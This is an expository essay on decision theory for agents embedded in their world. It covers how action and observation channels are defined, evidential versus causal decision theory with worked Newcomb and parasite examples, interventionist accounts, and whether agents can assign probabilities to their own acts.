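# Decision theory and the question of what an agent's inputs and outputs are

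## An agent, its channels and the two decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among possible acts, given its beliefs and values. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed it, and artificial intelligence researchers use it to define good behaviour for artificial agents. A decision problem usually specifies the available acts, the possible outcomes and a number for the value of each outcome. The theory then ranks the acts. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) remark that acts are basic to decision theory and that much of the formal work concerns how to evaluate them. They cite the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as "a proposition which is within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Applying this definition requires first deciding what the agent is and how far its power extends, and a physical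 description of the world does not settle either question.

### The standard model

In the standard model, an agent outputs an action in each cycle and its environment returns an observation. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical treatment of such agents, describes the agent as a system that has an internal state and, in each cycle, sends an output, perceives an input and updates that state. If part of the input is a reward, the agent's task is to maximise the sum of its future rewards.

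A history is the record of the exchange so far, with actions and observations alternating, starting with an action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. For example, a thermostat's policy might be to switch the heating on whenever its last reading was below 20 degrees. This rule also covers readings that the thermostat will never take.

The model also restricts what passes between the agent and its environment to sensory information coming in and motor outputs going out, according to Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work. This border is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. The most common formalisation, according to Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, consists of two Turing machines (idealised computers), each of which reads what the other writes. Nothing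 that happens in the environment machine can rewrite the agent machine or halt it. Real agents easily break this rule. A psychedelic mushroom changes how a person processes any information, and an agent that drops an anvil on its own head stops working.

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) add the converse restriction that the environment gets information about the agent only through the agent's actions. They call this model dualistic and consider it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go.

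*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an interface as a pair of finite sets, one of possible actions and one of possible observations, and notes that exchanging the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Whoever applies the model therefore has to decide which side is the agent, because the mathematics does not determine it.

### An agent inside its world

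*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their environment, explains the problem through two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and manipulates it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. His problem is to find the input that gives the best output.

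Emmy acts in the real world, in an environment that contains her, and she has no function to optimise. Her choice of action is a fact about that environment, and because she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the others. She is also smaller than the world she must model, is made of the same sort of parts, and can alter her own parts. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The survey lists the lack of well-defined input and output channels first among the difficulties in understanding such agents. It adds that these difficulties are connected. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case channels that seemed well defined no longer are.

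Alexei has a mathematical counterpart in AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learner. Demski and Garrabrant reproduce its formula in *Embedded Agents*. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more, and selects the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon. Every environment it considers is computable, but AIXI itself is not, so it cannot appear in any of them. Demski and Garrabrant find dualistic assumptions of this kind throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

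### Why a physical description has no inputs or outputs

A complete physical description of a room with Emmy in it would give the position of every particle at every moment, but it would not label anything as an input or an output. A human being, as Arbital puts it, is one particular collection of atoms, and the atoms inside are the same type as the atoms outside. Suppose light reaches Emmy's retina, a signal travels down a nerve, her finger closes on a switch, and current flows to a lamp. Each event follows from earlier ones by the same laws. One could call the nerve signal, the finger movement or the lighting of the lamp her action, and the equations of motion would hold equally well in each case.

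An agent's action channel, or output, is the set of physical events that count as what the agent does, and its observation channel, or input, is the set that count as what it learns. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* distinguishes a third-person list of all the possible worlds from a first-person perspective with choices and uncertainty, which a theorist has to add to the list.

Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, shows the same gap in a world with far fewer parts. That world is a two-dimensional grid of cells, each on or off, and a simple rule updates the cells at every step. *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* asks whether someone who controlled only a small region of the initial grid could bring about a chosen state of the game some number of steps later. The question makes sense, but the person asking it supplies the line between the controlled region and everything else, since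 the update rule is the same for every cell.

Permanently marking certain cells or particles as the agent's would not help either. *Towards information based space-time patterns as a foundation for agent representation* argues that any representation of agents in a dynamical system should be compatible with metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation. A fixed set of particles will not continue to correspond to an organism because the organism replaces its matter, and a fixed region will not because the organism moves. Counterfactual variation is even harder to accommodate, because a record of what happened does not include what the organism might have done instead.

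*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) treats the sharp boundary between agent and environment as a strong assumption of the standard model, and notes that the boundary also determines which kinds of interaction are possible. Even people who agree that an agent is present can disagree about where the boundary lies. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of how the person acts and observes, or it may be another object in the surroundings. They also discuss a learning algorithm that processes its observations with a neural network. An analyst can draw the boundary around all the network's layers and the random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and the choice affects important quantities, including the optimal policy.

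Abel and colleagues grant that it is natural to conclude that a different boundary just picks out a different agent. On that view, the two analysts are not disagreeing about anything, but somebody who wants advice gets little help. If the person with the stick and the person without it are two agents with two sets of acts, whoever is standing there still has to know which set to choose from.

### Savage's rule and what it presupposes

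Once the channels are in place, a rule for choosing can be very short. For the dualistic setting Everitt and colleagues use the rule of the statistician Leonard Savage, which is to take the action a that maximises

Σ P_a(e) u(e), summed over all outcomes e.

Here u(e) is the utility of the outcome e, and P_a(e) is the probability of e if the agent does a. In the one-shot case the agent acts once and receives e, so the outcome and the observation are the same.

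The rule requires a separate probability distribution for each act. Alexei has these distributions because the game is a function from button presses to pixels. The rule can't be applied without them, and it gives bad advice if they are wrong, as an exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates. A student deciding whether to study for an exam writes down two states, "will pass" and "won't pass". In either state she would have more fun if she had not studied, so she concludes that she should not study. She wrongly treats passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. Suppose she passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not, and that the utilities are 1 for passing and −8 for failing if she studies, and 5 for passing and −2 for failing if she does not. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 ×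 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

Savage's rule takes the values of P_a, here 0.9 and 0.2, as given. An agent inside the world has to get them from its beliefs about that world, in which its own act is one event among others. It can do this in two ways, and each defines a decision theory.

### The evidential and the causal rule

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by the outcomes expected on learning that the agent does it. An agent who follows EDT maximises

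Σ P(e|a) u(e),

where P(e|a) is an ordinary conditional probability: restrict attention to the possibilities in which the agent does a, and ask how likely e is among them.

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by the outcomes expected if an intervention brought it about. An agent who follows CDT maximises

Σ P(e|do(a)) u(e).

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's calculus of causation. It means setting the action variable to a, cutting every influence that normally determines that variable, and leaving the rest of the causal model unchanged.

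The two rules agree for the student as long as studying is related to passing only by helping to cause it. They can disagree when a hidden fact influences both the act and the outcome, because the act is then evidence about that fact but does not affect it. Everitt and colleagues point out that Savage's rule accommodates both theories, since P_a can be either P(e|a) or P(e|do(a)). Under Savage's formulation, whoever specifies the environment therefore decides whether the agent will act evidentially or causally.

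### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of disagreement is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and Nozick introduced to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. Nozick asks the reader to have enormous confidence in the predictor. Everitt and colleagues assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that, before the agent considers its own choice, the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty.

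Under EDT the act counts as evidence about the box. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability of the million is 0.99, so one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, the probability is 0.01, so both are worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Under CDT an intervention on the act cuts its link with the prediction, so the probability of the million stays at 0.5. One box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and both are worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000.

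| Act | Payoff if the opaque box is full | Payoff if it is empty | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Neither verdict is sensitive to the exact numbers. CDT values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the prior odds. EDT favours taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

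Those who favour taking one box point out that nearly everyone who did so left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the two-boxers' reply, which imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both boxes whether it is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it. Two-boxers also note that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make them rich. On this view, one-boxers end up richer because the predictor gave them better options, not because of their choice. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. The textbook sees no consensus in sight after more than fifty years.

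### A copy and a parasite

In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Suppose the other prisoner is an exact copy, meaning another physical system that runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs. An agent who follows EDT stays silent, because its silence is evidence that the copy is silent too. An agent who follows CDT confesses, because its act has no causal influence on the other cell. Everitt and colleagues call the connection between the two choices logical and note that an ordinary causal graph leaves it out. *Embedded Agency* says that whether you think you control both copies or only one may depend on where you draw the boundary around "yourself".

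In the parasite problem, most people's intuitions favor CDT instead of EDT. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts ill and attracts them to cats. An agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. On the usual analysis, an agent who follows EDT doesn't pet the kitten, because petting would be evidence of infection, and an agent who follows CDT does. Older versions of the problem use a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, which Everitt and colleagues find confusing now that everyone knows smoking does cause cancer. They judge a decision by how much utility the agent ends up with. By that standard, the agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem and pet the kitten in this one, so CDT gets the first problem wrong and EDT gets the second wrong.

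All of these problems involve a breach of the Cartesian boundary. Newcomb's predictor has information about the agent that it didn't get through the agent's actions. The parasite changes the agent's inclinations without going through its observations, much as the mushroom does, and the copy runs the agent's own decision procedure outside the boundary. Moving the boundary can change what a decision theory recommends. If the copy's choice counts as part of the agent's action, an intervention on that action sets what happens in both cells, and CDT favours silence.

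Savage's rule, EDT and CDT all refer to an action a and an observation e, but none of them includes a way to identify a and e among particles or cells. This requires a bridge rule, which specifies which physical events realise a given agent's actions and observations. What must someone specify about an agent's boundary before a decision theory can give advice, and how much does the advice depend on where they draw it?

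## When an action is also evidence about the world

An agent that is part of the world can regard its action both as an output it selects and as an effect of earlier conditions. Everitt and colleagues give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a way to procrastinate and may also be a sign of bad air in the room. In their model of such an agent, CDT and EDT differ in only one term.

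### The hidden state

The model has three variables. The hidden state s contains facts that the agent does not know when it decides but that may influence both what it does and what happens to it. The action is a. The percept e is what the agent then observes, and it carries the payoff. Causal influence runs from s to a, from s to e and from a to e, so the joint probability factors as

P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a|s) P(e|s, a).

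The middle factor describes the agent's own tendencies. In the parasite problem it gives the chance that an infected agent pets the kitten. An intervention do(a) deletes this factor and keeps the other two. Summing over the hidden states then gives a prediction for each theory:

EDT: P(e|a) = Σ P(s|a) P(e|s, a)

CDT: P(e|do(a)) = Σ P(s) P(e|s, a)

EDT and CDT use the same outcome for each combination of act and hidden state. They differ only in how they weight the hidden states, with EDT using P(s|a) and CDT using P(s).

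Suppose that half of all agents have the parasite, 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones pet the kitten, petting adds 1 to an agent's utility, and illness subtracts 10. The probability of infection is then 0.8 given petting and 0.2 given declining, so EDT values petting at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and declining at 0.2 × (−10) = −2. CDT uses a probability of 0.5 for both acts, which gives −4 for petting and −5 for declining.

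A defender of CDT can argue that an act under the agent's direct control should not change its beliefs about things the act does not affect. A defender of EDT can answer that an act carries information about hidden states if it is more likely in some of them than in others, even if it does not cause them. Everitt and colleagues think the conditions for disagreement are fairly common, since they only require that P(s|a), the probability of a hidden state s given the act a, differ from P(s) for some s that the act does not affect. For example, employers predict whether their employees will be trustworthy, parents predict what their children intend, and someone with access to a program's source code might predict its behavior even more accurately.

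### Acting more than once

In the sequential version, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept at each step of a fixed lifetime. The hidden state stays the same and may influence every action and percept, each of which may influence all later ones. The agent's model must give every available action a positive probability, because the agent cannot condition on an action it considers impossible. The agent chooses its policy by working backwards from the last step, so that it never plans an action it would refuse to take when the time came.

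Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend EDT. In action-evidential theory, the agent treats its next action as evidence and predicts the next percept e from P(e|h, a), where h is the history so far and a is the next action. In policy-evidential theory, the agent treats its whole policy as evidence, so it also conditions on everything the policy prescribes for later steps, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

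CDT has only one extension, which uses P(e|h, do(a)). One could try intervening on the whole remaining policy instead of the next action, but Proposition 7 of the paper proves that this makes no difference. An intervention on a future action deletes the factor that links that action to the hidden state, so it cannot shift the weights on the hidden states. The only factors left for the later steps are the probabilities of later percepts, and those sum to 1. What remains is

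Σ P(s|h) P(e|s, h, a),

which is also the result of intervening on the next action alone. The history h includes the agent's past actions. An agent who follows CDT therefore does learn about the hidden state from what it has done, and exempts only what it is about to do.

Everitt and colleagues implemented all three rules and ran them on five problems.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
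|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | don't sign, one box | don't sign, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Parasite | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| Parasite with a doctor | see the doctor, don't pet | skip the doctor, don't pet | see the doctor, pet |

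The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. The agent can sign before the prediction is made, so signing can influence it. For an agent who follows CDT, signing and then taking one box is worth $700,000, compared with $501,000 for refusing and taking both. An evidential agent already expects $990,000 from taking one box, so it has no reason to sign.

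In the third problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse, although looking is free. They foresee that once they saw the contents, their choice would no longer be evidence about what was in the box, and taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more whatever they saw.

The two evidential rules disagree only about whether to see the doctor, which reduces utility by 4 units and removes the risk of illness. Without the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, and an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once. Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten. The action-evidential agent puts the chance of falling ill at once at 0.4. After adding a small loss for the risk that remains after meeting a kitten, it values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent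 also takes into account from the start that it would not pet a kitten. This lowers its estimate of the chance of falling ill at once to 10/31, or about 0.32. It therefore values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and does not go.

Oddly, that drop from 0.4 to 0.32, and with it the value of staying at home, depends on the probability of an action that has no consequences. The rule conditions on the agent's actions matching its policy, and the model includes a second action even when no kitten appears. The model gives "yes" and "no" equal chances at that point, so conditioning on a policy of always answering "no" removes half of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once. If "no" were almost certain there, conditioning would remove hardly any of them. The chance of falling ill at once would then be about 0.49, and the same policy would be worth about −5.1, which is worse than paying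 the doctor.

### Merging the hidden states

Proposition 10 extends the one-step result to every step of a sequence. The action-evidential rule weights hidden states by P(s|h, a) and the causal rule weights them by P(s|h), but the two rules are otherwise identical. If there is only one possible hidden state, it has probability 1 under both rules, so they always agree. Policy-evidential theory can still differ from them, because later actions may be evidence about the next percept even when the hidden state is certain.

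Everitt and colleagues then point out that anyone can turn a model with many hidden states into a model with one by adding up the probabilities over all the hidden states and attributing to chance whatever those states explained. This doesn't change the probability of each action given the history, or of each percept given the history and the action. The evidential rules use only these probabilities, so their verdicts stay the same. The causal rule's verdict changes wherever it differed from the action-evidential rule's.

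Newcomb's problem shows how this works. In the original model the hidden state is the content of the opaque box, and the four combinations of content and choice have these probabilities:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Opaque box empty | 0.005 | 0.495 |

An intervention on the choice leaves the probability of a full box at 0.5, so CDT favours taking both boxes. If we merge the two hidden states, the agent still takes one box with probability 0.5 and still receives the million in 0.495/0.5 = 99% of those cases. But the choice no longer has a varying cause for an intervention to cut off, so P(million|do(one box)) is also 0.99. CDT then values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, as EDT does.

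The two models assign the same probability to every record of choices and payoffs, so no such record could distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the modeller must decide which uncertainty to put in the hidden state and which to attribute to chance. They describe finding a general principle for this decision as an open question.

The models do describe different causal structures. The merged model would fit a machine that fills the box after the agent chooses and matches the choice 99% of the time. Everitt and colleagues require a model's factors to follow the causal order, so someone who knows that the box was filled before the choice has grounds to reject the merged model, however well it fits the frequencies. The causal verdict therefore depends on a claim about what the act can influence, and on treating the act as unaffected by the things that influence it in the agent's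 own model.

### Choosing as intervening

In 1994 Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the dispute between the two camps is misplaced. They distinguished conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action to bring that event about. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, illustrates how this works with a hypothetical gene that causes both smoking and cancer, where smoking itself is harmless. He adds to the causal graph a variable for the intervention, which determines whether the person smokes and has no causes of its own in the graph. According to a standard axiom, the Causal Markov Condition, two variables in a graph are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or they have a common effect about which the agent already has information. The only link between the intervention and the gene is their common effect,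 smoking, which has not happened yet. The intervention is therefore no evidence about the gene.

On this account, both camps can follow the same rule and choose whatever makes the best outcome most likely, given the choice. The rule gives CDT's verdict if the agent conditions on the intervention, and EDT's if the agent conditions on the act itself. The camps disagree about whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes Glymour and Meek's claim that the dispute "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". Alexei can treat his button presses as interventions because they enter his game from outside. Emmy's decisions have causes in the same world as everything else, so she needs a reason to treat them as interventions.

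*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2015) extends the proposal to "exotic" situations, such as those with crystal balls or time travellers. Stern describes Hitchcock's position as a "causal decision metatheory", on which people use causal models to make explicit what they assume about a problem's structure and which question they are asking. On this view, the two models of Newcomb's problem are answers to different questions, and the mistake would be to switch between them without noticing.

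The exotic cases matter because the intervention is independent of the hidden state only as long as the agent has no information about the act or its effects. Stern imagines an oracle who tells a would-be smoker that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and that his lungs will blacken. Under some versions of CDT, the outcome is fixed whatever he does, so he may as well smoke. Others consider how likely cancer would be if he smoked, and under those he should abstain. An agent's background knowledge can also link an act to a hidden state when the two have no common cause. Stern's character Muggsy knows that he is short, and on his planet two genes cause shortness, one of which also promotes smoking and the other lung cancer. If he abstains, he has some evidence that he lacks the smoking gene, which makes the cancer gene a likelier explanation of his height. EDT therefore gives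 him a reason to smoke, although he dislikes smoking. He no longer has that reason if he conditions on an intervention instead.

Stern thinks an agent is not always entitled to assume that it intervenes. He argues that one can specify Newcomb's problem so that the agent should regard intervening as impossible, or should be unsure whether it can intervene. He considers both versions genuine decision problems, on which a decision theory has to give advice.

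In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz describes a case of the first kind. The causes of the agent's choice determine it completely, and the predictor sometimes errs only because her evidence about those causes is imperfect. Nothing independent of those causes can act as an intervention, yet the agent still has to choose. Schwarz notes that robots make decisions, though hardly anyone thinks they have free will that escapes prior causes. He then supposes that random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes produce the act. These fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense, but the agent does not control them, so evaluating its options should not mean evaluating the twitches they cause.

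His other objection, which he credits to Stern, concerns an agent who is unsure of the chances and gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, an intervention and a certain outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and on the second each has a chance of 0.1. The two events are independent under each hypothesis, but learning that the intervention occurs raises the agent's credence in the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9. Its credence in the outcome therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent who conditioned on the intervention would be acting on a spurious correlation, which CDT was meant to prevent.

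Schwarz recommends going back to the versions of CDT that the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms gave in the early 1980s. The agent lists hypotheses about how outcomes depend on its acts, evaluates each act under each hypothesis K, and weighs the results by its present credence in K:

Σ Cr(K) Σ Cr(O|a, K) V(O),

where the outer sum runs over the hypotheses, the inner sum over the outcomes O, Cr is the agent's credence and V is value. In Newcomb's problem the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty, and the formula favours taking both. It has the same form as Everitt and colleagues' formula for CDT, with K in place of s, and it never mentions interventions. I think Schwarz is right that this removes the need for an act with no prior causes. But the list of hypotheses now does all the work. An agent who used the merged model as its only K would take one box.

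### Causation from the agent's point of view

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, describes a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for a correct bet on heads and $50 for a correct bet on tails. A reliable informant tells the bettor that when they bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Based on the coin's chances alone, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Based on the informant's figures, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50. Price argues that causal beliefs cannot settle which pair of values is right without the agent's evidence.

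Lewis held that someone with such information about the outcome of a chance process should follow it rather than the chances, so he should bet on tails. Suppose the person can also decline to bet. The informant's figures then hold only if the person bets, but Lewis's decision theory requires credences that do not depend on the act. The only such credences available come from the coin, and they favour heads. Adding the option to decline therefore appears to reverse the advice, even though nobody would take that option, since the bet costs nothing. Lewis exempted such cases from his theory, but Price replies that some of them are Newcomb problems, and that exempting those excludes the cases in which the dispute matters most.

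Price proposes defining causal dependence by its role in deliberation. An agent's causal beliefs are then those that guide how confident it should be in each outcome given each of its acts, as judged from its own position as the one deciding. He models this on Lewis's definition of chance by its role in guiding credence. If taking one box makes the million 99% likely from the agent's position, then the million causally depends on the choice in this sense, and CDT and EDT both favour taking one box. Price allows that someone may prefer to take the notion of causation from physics, but says they should then accept that the rational choice in this case doesn't follow causation, and should still take one box. He sides with the causal theorists on more realistic problems, such as the medical ones.

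Price expects the complaint that he has merely changed the meaning of "causation". The causalist's more substantial reply is that causal structure is a fact about the world, which neither a modeller nor an agent can choose. Price quotes Lewis's claim that a person "would get his million or not regardless of whether he took his thousand". An experiment could bear this out. Suppose that, after the predictor has filled the box, someone tosses a coin to decide whether each subject takes one box or both. If the contents belong in the hidden state, the two groups will find the million equally often. If the merged model has the causal order right, 99% of the one-boxers and 1% of the two-boxers will find it. The models' predictions differ in this experiment, although they are the same when subjects choose freely.

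This seems to me a good answer to the charge that the hidden state is arbitrary, because it gives the modeller a rule, which is to include everything that the act cannot influence. It is less persuasive to a one-boxer, because the coin toss replaces the subjects' own decisions, and the one-boxer's evidence was about people who decide for themselves. It also assumes that we already know which event is the act.

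### Intervening on the decision theory

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) accepts that causal structure is objective and asks what happens if the intervention comes earlier in the causal chain than the action. He adds a variable for the decision theory a person follows and another for the person's beliefs about the world. He then takes the position of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to adopt one theory, for example through education, and compares theories by the average utility that would result.

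Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this standard if people's beliefs are correct and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. Under the same conditions, his own theory, personal decision theory, does at least as well as any other. Its followers each maximise what they themselves would get, whereas followers of CDT, as he defines it, maximise the average over the population. If smoking is good for most people and bad for some, every follower of CDT with correct beliefs will smoke, while followers of personal decision theory with correct beliefs will smoke only if smoking is good for them. Sjölander represents a person as one complete setting of all the background factors in the model, including those that determine whether the person carries the gene. Once these factors are fixed, an act has the same outcome whether the person chooses it or it is imposed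 from outside. Causal and evidential reasoning then coincide, as they do in Everitt and colleagues' model when there is only one hidden state.

In Newcomb's problem the second condition can fail, because the predictor may detect which theory a person follows. Followers of CDT take both boxes, and followers of EDT take only the opaque one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let x be the sum in the transparent box, z the sum that may be in the opaque one, and Δ how much switching from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects the person to take both boxes. Switching gains x and loses zΔ on average, so CDT does better when Δ < x/z. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, this threshold is 0.001. If the predictor reads people's body language or neural activity, Δ could easily exceed 0.001, and EDT would then do better. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, Δ is zero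 and CDT does better by $1,000. In both cases, intervening on the act alone in the same causal graph favours taking both boxes.

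## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own actions

Once an agent's action is an event in the world, a probabilistic model of that world gives the action a probability. For example, an agent in the parasite problem who does not know whether it is infected should expect to pet the kitten with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the average of the rates for infected and healthy agents. EDT depends on this number, because it values an act a by P(e|a), and the usual definition of a conditional probability is

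P(e|a) = P(e and a) / P(a).

Some philosophers deny that an agent can have a value for P(a) while deciding whether to do a. If they are right, EDT in its usual form has a problem. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) credits this point to Wolfgang Spohn.

### The argument that deliberation excludes prediction

Spohn argued in 1977 that the probabilities of acts play no role in decision making. People choose the act they like most, "be its probability as it may", so there is no point in attributing such probabilities to them. Isaac Levi, who coined the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction, has a more elaborate argument. He calls an option admissible if the principles of rational choice do not rule it out. The argument of Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, runs roughly as follows:

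1. The principles of rational choice sometimes rule something out, so in some decisions an available option is inadmissible.
2. An agent who has probabilities for its options, and bets in line with them, must be certain that it will choose an admissible option.
3. An option that the agent is certain it will not choose is not available to it.
4. By 2 and 3, only admissible options are available to such an agent, which contradicts 1.
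5. An agent who faces a decision of the kind described in 1 therefore has no probabilities for its options.

The argument for the second premise uses a bet. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $10 if it does a. The agent decides about the ticket and the act together, so it can make sure that it wins. If the ticket costs $9.99, the agent should buy it, do a and gain a cent. At $10 it breaks even. On a common view, an agent's probability for an event is its fair price for a ticket that pays if the event happens, divided by the prize. The agent's probability for a is then 1 and its probability for b is 0, however slight its preference.

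Levi argues that act probabilities would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, not that they are incoherent. An agent could have them but could not use them to calculate expected values. In Newcomb's problem, one works out how likely the million is given each choice from how often people choose as predicted and how likely each prediction is. Because these figures together entail a probability for each choice, Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, and so not a case in which CDT conflicts with its rivals. He accepts theories that start from the probability of each outcome given each act and do not use the probability of the act itself, as Savage's rule does with P_a.

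Rabinowicz suggests that EDT could take the same way out and treat P(e|a) as basic, leaving P(a) undefined. He also shows how easily P(a) comes back. Suppose the opaque box is full in 99% of the cases in which the agent takes one box and in 1% of those in which it takes both. Suppose also that the agent takes one box in 99% of the cases in which the box is full and in 1% of those in which it is empty. Then

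P(one box) = 0.01 + 0.98 P(full)

P(full) = 0.01 + 0.98 P(one box),

and the only solution is 0.5 for both. Anyone who accepts both statements about the predictor's reliability has already accepted a probability for their own choice.

### Hájek's reply

*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) argues that agents can, and sometimes must, have probabilities for their options. Hájek denies that a rational agent has to be certain of its own rationality, since its evidence for this is rarely conclusive and it might stop being rational before it acts. An agent that is certain it will choose an admissible option has nothing to deliberate about if it sees at once which options are admissible. If it needs time to work this out, it cannot rule out the inadmissible ones until it has done so.

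Hájek also objects to the third premise. Someone who is certain that she will order the red wine is still able to order the white, though Levi counts an option as available only if the agent's beliefs leave it open. She can also use the principles of choice to confirm that she was right to reject the white. Hájek adds that if the two wines are equally good, the principles rule out neither, yet she still has a genuine choice to make. She may toss a fair coin to decide, and then she ought to give each wine a probability of ½.

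Rabinowicz objects to the argument's use of bets. He argues that an agent may be willing to buy the ticket and do a without being willing to buy the ticket considered on its own. In the same way, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that an agent can consider the bet on its own only when it is not deliberating. Rabinowicz eventually concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting rate for its options, because the offer of a bet gives it a new reason to act. He concludes that betting rates do not always measure probabilities. This is more plausible than concluding that the agent has no probabilities for its options, since a quantity can exist even if the attempt to measure it changes it.

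Hájek begins his positive case by observing that a deliberating agent is uncertain about what it will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Suppose someone is choosing between jobs at two universities, and one raises its offer by $10,000. She would naturally think it more likely that she will go there, even though she is still deliberating.

A ban on act probabilities would also extend to everything the act is evidence about. A man who believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq could not assign a probability to her worrying while he chose between Iraq and Italy. An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against its copy could not assign a probability to the copy's choice. Someone who knows a great deal about two agents, and knows that he is one of them but not which, would have to give up his probabilities for both agents' choices to be sure of complying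 with the ban.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are ordinary. Before lunch, their detective Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it through. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she has not yet arrived at another figure. Liu and Price regard deliberation as a similar kind of updating, but about one's own future actions. They grant that one could keep the old figure on record and call it a credence, so the dispute is partly about words.

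The verbal question matters less for an agent that is a program with a model of the world. If the model contains a probability for the program's own output, the program may use it in calculations. The agent starts to have problems when it becomes too sure of what it will do.

### The five-and-ten problem

If P(a) = 0, the formula for P(e|a) divides zero by zero, so Everitt and colleagues require every action to have a positive probability. This conflicts with another standard assumption, that a probability distribution gives probability 1 to every fact that logic alone establishes. As *Embedded Agency* points out, an agent that satisfies this assumption and knows its own source code should know its own action and give every other action a probability of zero.

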